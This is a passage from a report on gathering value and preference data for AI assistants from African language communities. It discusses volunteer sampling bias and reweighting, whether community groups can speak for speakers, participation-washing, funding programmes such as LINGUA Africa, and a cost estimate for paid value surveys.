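Recruiting more volunteers reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias. With 100 volunteers, chance typically moves the result by about 5 points in either direction. With 10,000, chance moves it by only about 0.5 points, but the result settles around 52.5%, so the project becomes very confident in a wrong estimate. A random sample of seven speakers would typically be off by about 17 points, roughly the same error as with the 10,000 volunteers.

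The standard remedy is reweighting, in which some people's answers count for more so that the group matches the population. Among 100 volunteers, the 90 graduates together get a weight of 20% and the ten non-graduates get 80%. If $p_g$ and $p_n$ are the shares of volunteers in each group who back the rule, the estimate is

$$0.2\,p_g + 0.8\,p_n$$

On average this gives the right answer, 70%. But each non-graduate now counts 36 times as much as each graduate, and if one of the ten changes their mind, the estimate moves by 8 points. The typical chance error rises from 5 points to about 11:

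$$\sqrt{0.2^2 \times \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{90} + 0.8^2 \times \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{10}} \approx 0.11$$

A larger group helps with this part of the problem. With 10,000 volunteers, including 1,000 non-graduates, the error falls to about 1.1 points.

The reweighted estimate is still reliable only if the non-graduates who volunteer are typical of those who don't. They may well not be, since many will have joined through a graduate friend. If only 60% of the non-graduate volunteers back the rule, the reweighted estimate is 58%, however many people take part. The volunteers' answers wouldn't reveal the error, so to find it the project would have to ask some non-graduates who hadn't volunteered.

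Reweighting also needs data that many projects lack. It can't correct for gender in the early Pashto data, where almost nobody stated it, or make the Zambian students represent people over 25, because the sample has nobody that old. *VAANI*, by contrast, had more than 200 speakers over 70, though they made up only 0.15% of the total. If the project had asked them all a question about values, their answers would have been worth analysing, with the same doubt about whether they were typical.

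A volunteer group with too many young men can still produce a good speech dataset if it includes enough recordings of each kind of voice, because extra recordings of young men don't change how an old woman pronounces a word. The same group can produce a misleading opinion survey, because each additional young man shifts the overall percentages toward young men's views.

### Resembling people and speaking for them

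People can represent a group by resembling it, as a random sample does, or by having the authority to speak for it, as an elected official does. Even a perfect sample lacks that authority. If 1,200 randomly chosen Hausa speakers answer a survey, their answers show what Hausa speakers think, but the other speakers haven't authorized them to make an agreement with a company on everyone's behalf. An elected council could make one even if its members were richer and older than the people who voted for them.

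Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), writing about AI in *Power to the People?*, argue that citizens in a democracy have a right to shape the rules that govern their lives, and that decision-makers answer to them. A participatory exercise organized by a company can't replace this democratic control, however well it is run. Matters such as law enforcement need a stronger kind of approval than a workshop can give.

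Māori speakers working with Te Hiku recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. The community then refused to give companies the data. A refusal like this requires people whom the community accepts as entitled to refuse, and some way for others in the community to object, but it doesn't require a representative sample.

Masakhane's members can decide what it works on and with whom. Masakhane uses this power to turn away what it calls "parachute research", in which outsiders bring ideas with no clear value to its mission. But anyone can join, and Yoruba and Luo speakers have not elected the members to speak for them. The members' authority covers only their own work and data, so if a company asked Masakhane to approve an assistant's advice on family money on behalf of all Yoruba speakers, it could not properly do so.

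The Buganda Kingdom's support was a good way to reach Luganda speakers, but it doesn't show what they think about an AI system, so asking a traditional authority wouldn't replace asking them. Birhane and colleagues caution that in the 1920s the British ran African colonies through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look like local participation. A company that picks which elders to consult could make its own decisions look like local participation without meaning to.

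### The case for asking communities

Despite these problems, a developer has four good reasons to involve communities rather than rely only on a survey firm.

Trust affects who takes part. Many contributors to *AfriVoices-KE* didn't want to give their ID or phone numbers, and some doubted the project's intentions. Trusted local organisers, clear explanations and partnerships with government offices helped. Potential contributors in Kenya often asked Krewer's interviewees, "Where are our voices going?" A stranger with a questionnaire would find it hard to answer that convincingly, and people who don't trust the questioner may hide what they think about religion or family.

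Ousidhoum and colleagues point out that the commercial platforms where researchers usually find annotators have few speakers of many languages. For those languages, the realistic alternative to a volunteer community may be a few people who speak a related language.

Community members also know about dialect differences that outsiders miss. Ousidhoum and colleagues write that some projects have treated North African Arabic as one language, although its dialects differ greatly. A local speaker would notice if a question about school fees used the wrong country's Arabic.

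Members of a community can change the question, while a survey respondent who thinks it is wrong can usually only skip it. Aya's volunteers, for example, disputed the coordinators' assumptions about which varieties were separate languages and which were dialects. Being able to change the question matters most to people who have been kept out of the discussion. In an article from the AI Now Institute, a member of the Masakhane African Languages Hub recalls starting the work after being "rejected in rooms" where people doubted that African languages were worth writing about.

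For these reasons, communities may produce better questions and more honest answers, but their members' opinions still may not match everyone else's.

### When participation changes nothing

The best-known criticism is that organisations use participation to make decisions look fair without changing them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. Their example is cities that require public workshops before approving building projects. The experts hold the workshop, listen politely and then build what they had already planned.

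Sloane and colleagues divide participation into work, consultation and justice. Participation as work includes labelling images or correcting a map, and the people who do it are often unpaid or even unaware that they are helping to train a model. In consultation, designers briefly ask people for their opinions. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that in such a partnership the community helps decide whether to build a model at all.

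By this standard, a contractor who ranks chatbot answers is doing work, and the people in Meta's forums on AI agents were consulted. Masakhane's translation project comes closer to justice because its members chose the problem, built the models and judged the results.

Birhane and colleagues agree that Masakhane gave its members real influence. But like the makers of NOODL, they worry that companies will benefit more than speakers will from what volunteers publish. They add that companies may even become the accepted authorities on African languages. Six of the paper's seven authors listed Google or DeepMind as their employer, so some people inside the industry share these concerns.

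Their other objection is that the people missing from participatory projects are usually the very worst-off, including those who can't read well, have no spare time or don't know the right people. This fits the Kenyan figures, and Krewer's finding that people join through friends helps explain it. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* adds that technical skill, access to devices and the culture of the project also help determine who contributes.

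Efforts to recruit underrepresented groups are worthwhile but don't always succeed. The Common Voice communities held events for women, older people and rural areas, and recruited organisers from different groups of speakers. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) praises Masakhane but argues that some speakers may have no motive to join, so researchers should take on the burden of approaching them. Payment can also help people who can't afford to volunteer. The Kenyan project paid its contributors, set quotas and used local organisers, but still recruited few older people.

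Organisers also have a lot of power, because they decide whom to invite. If every organiser is a teacher, the participants will be people who get on well with teachers. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines how such go-betweens, whom it calls brokers, manage differences in power between developers and the people they consult.

Volunteer communities can be criticized for excluding people, but developers already get value data from small groups of contractors, who weren't chosen to resemble the world's speakers either. A community of Hausa-speaking students would add views that are missing now, which is a fair reason to include them, as long as nobody reports their answers as "what Hausa speakers want".

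Masakhane can point to ways that participation has changed its members' lives. Nekoto and colleagues report that more than ten participants in the translation project went on to publish at conference workshops. Birhane and colleagues note that benefits like new skills and a sense of power build up slowly and are hard to measure, so a crude cost-benefit analysis could miss them. That's true, but a company could use the same argument to defend an exercise that achieved nothing.

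Some effects are easy to check, though. Before the exercise starts, a developer can publish which decisions are still open and who will make them. Afterwards, it can publish what people asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. If no decision is open, the exercise is at best research, and participants should know that before they give up their time. Sloane and colleagues propose a public database of failed participation so that later projects can learn from it. A full record would show whether participants had any influence, but it wouldn't give them authority over everyone else.

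### What a self-selected group can and can't show

A volunteer group is good at finding out that a particular problem, answer or preference exists. Suppose an assistant tells users to pay school fees through a bank, and a volunteer points out that many people in her village have no account. That problem is real regardless of who she is or how she joined. The same is true if a volunteer finds a mistranslated question or gives a sensible answer that no model had offered. One Igbo speaker who sincerely prefers that the assistant recommend refusing the cousin is enough to disprove the claim that all Igbo speakers prefer the gift.

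A problem's absence from volunteers' answers is much weaker evidence than its presence, so a community can add questions to a list but can't show that the list is complete. Suppose 5% of non-graduates would mention the problem with bank accounts and no graduate would. A random group of 100 speakers includes about 80 non-graduates, and the chance that none of them mentions it is $0.95^{80}$, or about 2%. The volunteer group has only ten non-graduates, so the chance is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

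Experiments within a group are in between. A project could randomly give half its volunteers one wording of the question about school fees and half another. A large difference between the halves would show that the wording affected these people's answers, and would be a good reason to test it more widely. But the effect could be smaller or larger among people with less schooling.

Unless the project has outside evidence that its self-selected volunteers are typical, their answers can't show what percentage of speakers hold a view, whether most speakers want something, or whether one rule is more popular than another. A reward model trained on those answers passes the error on to the assistant. If the project had asked volunteers to choose between an answer that follows the rule on school fees and one that doesn't, and they had split in the same proportions, the fitted lead would be $\ln(52.5/47.5)$,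 or about 0.10. For the whole population it would be 0.85.

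## What the work costs, and how funding changed it

Reaching people who wouldn't volunteer takes money. The language-data communities began with very little, but foundations and technology companies now fund many of their projects. The money pays for contracts, training and coordinators. It also gives funders influence over which subjects the data covers and who may use it.

### From co-authors to contracts

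The people who marked names in news articles for MasakhaNER in 2021 were unpaid but became co-authors of the paper. Mbogho and colleagues consider this a viable alternative to crowdsourcing, because members of a community like Masakhane already know the work and want to do it. But authorship is worth much more to a student who wants an academic career than to a farmer or a retired nurse, so it tends to attract people from universities.

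*AfrIFact*, the fact-checking dataset of 2026, had a paid team of 45. It consisted of 30 annotators, ten language coordinators, three "meta-annotators" and two administrative assistants. Each of the ten African languages had three annotators and a coordinator, all native speakers. The work went as follows:

1. The project appointed coordinators who had experience of similar work.
2. Annotators signed contracts that stated the purpose of the data and their pay.
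3. Everyone had training in fact-checking, with videos and written guides to the tools.
4. Annotators completed trial tasks, and the coordinators checked these before the real work began.
5. Annotators wrote claims and labelled them as supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the document. They could skip an unsuitable document without penalty.

The project paid everyone "in accordance with international wage standards" but published no rate. There is no single international wage, so other projects can't use that phrase to set a budget. The paper does report that running OpenAI's GPT models for the tests cost close to \$400.

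The paper thanks its 30 annotators by name, but none of them is among its 19 authors. Contracts probably opened the work to people who couldn't afford to do it unpaid. The contracts also made the annotators employees on someone else's study, with less say over its subject than Masakhane's first members had. AfriGuard's team had the same structure.

For value data, pay has a further advantage over authorship, because it doesn't put contributors' names on a public list.

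### Kenya and Ghana

Mbogho and colleagues had a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which Google.org, the Rockefeller Foundation and two government-backed agencies set up to pay for datasets. The team paid small stipends to contributors and monthly salaries to 12 data collection leads. In a year, the team collected 30,000 sentences in each of three languages, or about 7,500 per lead, and translated them into Swahili. The leads also had to recruit people, write sentences themselves and correct everyone's spelling, grammar and translations.

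Many people were keen to help preserve their languages, but Mbogho and colleagues concluded that funding is essential for wider participation, especially if a project needs a lot of data quickly. They drew this conclusion from experience and didn't compare paid and unpaid groups, though it fits their observation that early excitement often faded.

The leads recommended contributors they knew were good at the language. Mbogho and colleagues call this selective crowdsourcing and chose it because a random crowd might have produced worse data. They doubt it would work for a large, urgent project, which might have to accept poor sentences and filter them out afterwards.

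People tend to recommend others like themselves, so personal recommendation is a bad way to decide whose opinions to collect, even though it works well for finding someone who can spell Kidaw'ida. A project collecting people's values could use recommendations to hire its question writers and interviewers, and then choose the people they interview at random.

Some of the work is easy to overlook. Mbogho and colleagues describe a Ugandan project where contributors without computers wrote their sentences by hand, so someone had to type them up.

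Other projects' records are little help in planning a budget. In *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) examined 36 core studies and found little guidance on how to pay annotators or settle their disagreements at scale. They describe community efforts as feasible and valuable but ad hoc and short of resources. They also note that a review can't include projects that failed without publishing anything. The published record therefore probably makes this work look easier and cheaper than it is.

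### Who pays now, and on what terms

Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub jointly ran LINGUA Africa, the largest recent grant call for African languages to involve Masakhane. Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Microsoft, Partners Launch \$1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative*, put its value at over \$1 million. In August, Bwire (2026), in *Africa’s AI Push Targets Languages Spoken by 500 Million People*, reported that the languages of the 26 winning projects have over 500 million speakers. If the total was close to \$1 million, the average project received about \$38,000.

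The funders chose the priority areas: farming and food, education, health, access to finance, and government services. Applicants then proposed projects. Microsoft suggested up to \$50,000 in cash for creating data, \$100,000 for building models or tools, and \$250,000 for putting them to use. A group that mainly wanted to ask people questions would therefore have fallen under data creation, the category with the smallest suggested grants.

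Projects could also get credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud computing services, worth up to \$400,000 in the top category. Credits are useful for training a speech model, but projects can't pay interviewers with them, and wages make up most of the cost of collecting data on people's values.

The winning projects follow these priorities. Ten of the 26 titles in Microsoft's list of winners mention health or medicine, and none mentions asking people how an AI system should behave. Some of the winners will still have to decide how their systems should behave. SemaShambani, for example, will advise Kenyan farmers about crops and credit in six languages. If a farmer asks it about borrowing money for a cousin's school fees, the answer will reflect somebody's values, whether or not anyone has asked Kenyan farmers about theirs.

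The funding is also spread unevenly across languages. Swahili appears in five of the 26 projects, while Tjwao and Doma share a single project with Tonga. Five of the winning organisations are based outside Africa.

The funders also require every project to contribute openly licensed resources that others can reuse in research, open models and applications. In an earlier European call, the *LINGUA Open Call*, Microsoft asked for "fully open licensed" datasets. A community that wanted benefits in return for its data, as under the little-used NOODL licence, would have to persuade the funders that such terms count as open.

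Masakhane helped evaluate the applications through its Hub, so people from the volunteer movement now help decide which groups get money. That is probably better than leaving the choice to the companies, but it puts Masakhane in an awkward position because other communities, such as HausaNLP, have to apply to it for support.

African Next Voices, the programme behind the speech datasets *Swivuriso* and *AfriVoices-KE*, covers 12 languages in South Africa and Kenya alone. Its organisers set the main subjects, and local speakers wrote the prompts.

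ATLAS Umoja AI began in July 2026, backed by the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. The other founding partners are GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, and four companies. They plan to share datasets and expertise and to attract investment. No volunteer language community is among the founders. GSMA has also partnered with the United Nations Development Programme to turn early African language projects into commercially viable services, according to Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation*.

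The biggest plan came in September 2026, when the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) introduced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reported that the members were still working out how to govern it. A secretariat will track what each member has promised, and the foundation may encourage members to fill gaps. The target is a number of people who can use AI in their own language, so the coalition could meet it without asking any of them how the AI should behave.

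### An estimate for value data

The estimate below of what it would cost to ask people about their values is rough. Neither *AfrIFact* nor the Kenyan project published an hourly wage, so all the wages and times are assumptions.

Suppose a project works in $L = 10$ languages. In each it interviews $G = 6$ groups, which are men and women in three age bands, with $N = 100$ people per group. Each person answers $Q = 30$ questions, which take $m = 4$ minutes each, and earns $w = 5$ dollars an hour. The participants' pay, in dollars, is

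$$L \times G \times N \times Q \times \frac{m}{60} \times w = 10 \times 6 \times 100 \times 30 \times \frac{4}{60} \times 5 = 60{,}000$$

The project also needs staff. Interviewers would read the questions and answers aloud so that people who can't read could take part. The estimate allows four hours per person interviewed, half of it for travelling and finding the right household.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
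|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6,000 people × 2 hours × \$5 | \$60,000 |
| Interviewers | 6,000 interviews × 4 hours × \$5 | \$120,000 |
| Question writers | 30 people × 80 hours × \$5 | \$12,000 |
| Language coordinators | 10 people × 6 months × \$1,000 | \$60,000 |
| Total | | \$252,000 |

The \$252,000 total is about \$25,000 per language, or \$1.40 for each of the 180,000 choices. It leaves out transport, phones, software and the researchers' salaries. Every item is a wage, so doubling all the wages would double the total to \$504,000.

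The typical error for each group is about 5 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many people and raise the cost to \$792,000, even if the same coordinators could manage the extra work.

At the lower wages, a \$50,000 LINGUA Africa data grant would pay for about two languages, and \$1 million would pay for about 40. Today's large language models meaningfully support a similar number of African languages, about 42 according to Vota (2026) in *Apply Now*.

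Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Repeating the exercise in 2,000 of them would cost about \$50 million, or 5% of the \$1 billion that Pollard says the Gates Foundation has committed to AI projects in health, education and farming. A large funder could afford that, but finding 2,000 coordinators and holding 1.2 million interviews would be harder. Some languages may not have 600 adult speakers.

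In their plan for Ghana, Issaka and colleagues want researchers to begin, within one or two years, building translation data for the 11 languages that the government sponsors in schools. They expect covering all 73 of the country's living indigenous languages to take more than five years.

A project collecting people's values may not need to cover every language, though. A random sample of Ghanaians would include speakers of small languages in proportion to their numbers, and many could answer in a second language. The project would have to check whether people answer differently in their second language, and pay for more translations if they do.

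### What gets cheaper with size

A project can write its consent forms, training videos and software once and use them in every language. *AfrIFact* also saved labour on its health data. Annotators wrote and labelled 848 claims in English, and translators put them into ten languages, which gave 9,328 items in all. An automatic quality score picked out doubtful translations, which coordinators and translators corrected or flagged as poor.

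For culture and news, the team started from documents in each language, and annotators wrote claims about them. This took more work but covered subjects that an English source might have lacked. A values project could divide its questions the same way, translating a question about whether an assistant should keep a medical secret and having local speakers write the questions about family duties.

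Finding more coordinators is much harder. Each new language needs someone who speaks it, can manage annotators and is trusted by the participants. The AfriSenti team struggled even to find Oromo annotators. Reusing an existing team is the cheapest way to make another dataset, which may be why *AfrIFact* and AfriGuard cover the same ten languages. Each dataset made this way adds to the advantage of languages that already have coordinators.

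Agreements with communities don't get much cheaper as a project grows, either. A template can list the choices about credit, withdrawal and benefits, but a Dholuo group's decision doesn't bind a Wolof group, so somebody has to hold the meetings again with each community.

The questions also go out of date. For its health data, *AfrIFact* left out short-term reports and other documents that would soon become obsolete. A value project can't avoid change as easily, because new AI abilities raise new questions. Once an assistant can send money as well as give advice, it is no longer enough to ask what it should say about the cousin's school fees. People also need to say whether it may pay a relative without checking first. Repeating the full round every year would cost another \$252,000 each time. Going back to the same people would save some of the interviewers' time, but those who had moved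 away or lost interest would drop out.

### Many small projects or one large one

*Participation in the age of foundation models* argues that participation and scale are in direct tension. A company designs a general-purpose model for every use and user, so the people the model affects are too many and too different to shape it together meaningfully. In a project for one clinic or newspaper, the people affected can discuss actual cases and see what changes.

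The same paper suggests working at a middle level, where people in one field, such as medicine or journalism, would agree on shared rules, data and tools that separate projects in that field could build on. On this view, local efforts don't have to grow into a single worldwide consultation. Thirty communities could each write guidance for the assistants that their own clinics or farmers use, even if they disagreed with one another.

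This reply works well if somebody can adapt the assistant locally. It works less well for the general chatbot on a person's phone, because its developer still has to choose default behaviour for everyone. Thirty separate reports could inform that choice but not settle it.

Small projects can also waste money. Issaka and colleagues found that few of the 36 Ghanaian studies had released their data or models, so each new project largely repeated the work of the last. They recommend a shared hub but leave open whether a university, a government body or an African research network should run it. For value data, communities could share a file format and a few questions, and write their other questions themselves. Other groups could then reuse the data without merging the communities' opinions.

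### Pay, independence and unpaid work

An outside funder can influence a project through the choice of subjects, which is made before any answers are collected. But a project can still publish results that are unwelcome to a company that funds it. *AfrIFact*, which Google.org helped pay for, tested Google's Gemma models among others. It reported that without worked examples, most of the models scored about 33% in African languages, no better than guessing among three labels.

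That independence would be harder to keep when collecting value data, because the questions might be about the funder. Anthropic or Google could find it awkward to pay for a survey in which people say its assistant should refuse fewer requests or collect less data. A government might dislike a question about when an assistant should criticise ministers. A project can protect itself by having several funders and by securing the right to publish all its questions and results before work starts. The contract should also say who may remove a question.

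Paying participants may also lead them to say what they think the payer wants. Fixed hourly pay reduces this risk, especially if the interviewer makes clear that no answer earns more. Paying per item is worse because it rewards speed, and bonuses for approved answers would reward conformity.

Asking for unpaid work that companies may profit from is easiest to defend as fair in a project like Masakhane's early translation work. The volunteers chose the goals, learned skills and put their names to the results. They had their own reasons for doing the work, and they controlled it. The request is much harder to defend when a company writes the questions and uses the answers to improve a product.

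A community can run its own project and still end up giving companies free data, depending on the licence. Mbogho and colleagues, for example, released their Kenyan recordings under CC0, which lets anyone use them without paying. Contributors received small stipends for their time but no share of any later profits.

Cost is a poor reason not to pay participants. In the estimate above, using unpaid participants would save \$60,000, or 24% of the budget, but it would make the sample less representative, because people who need the time to earn a living are the most likely to refuse two hours of unpaid work.
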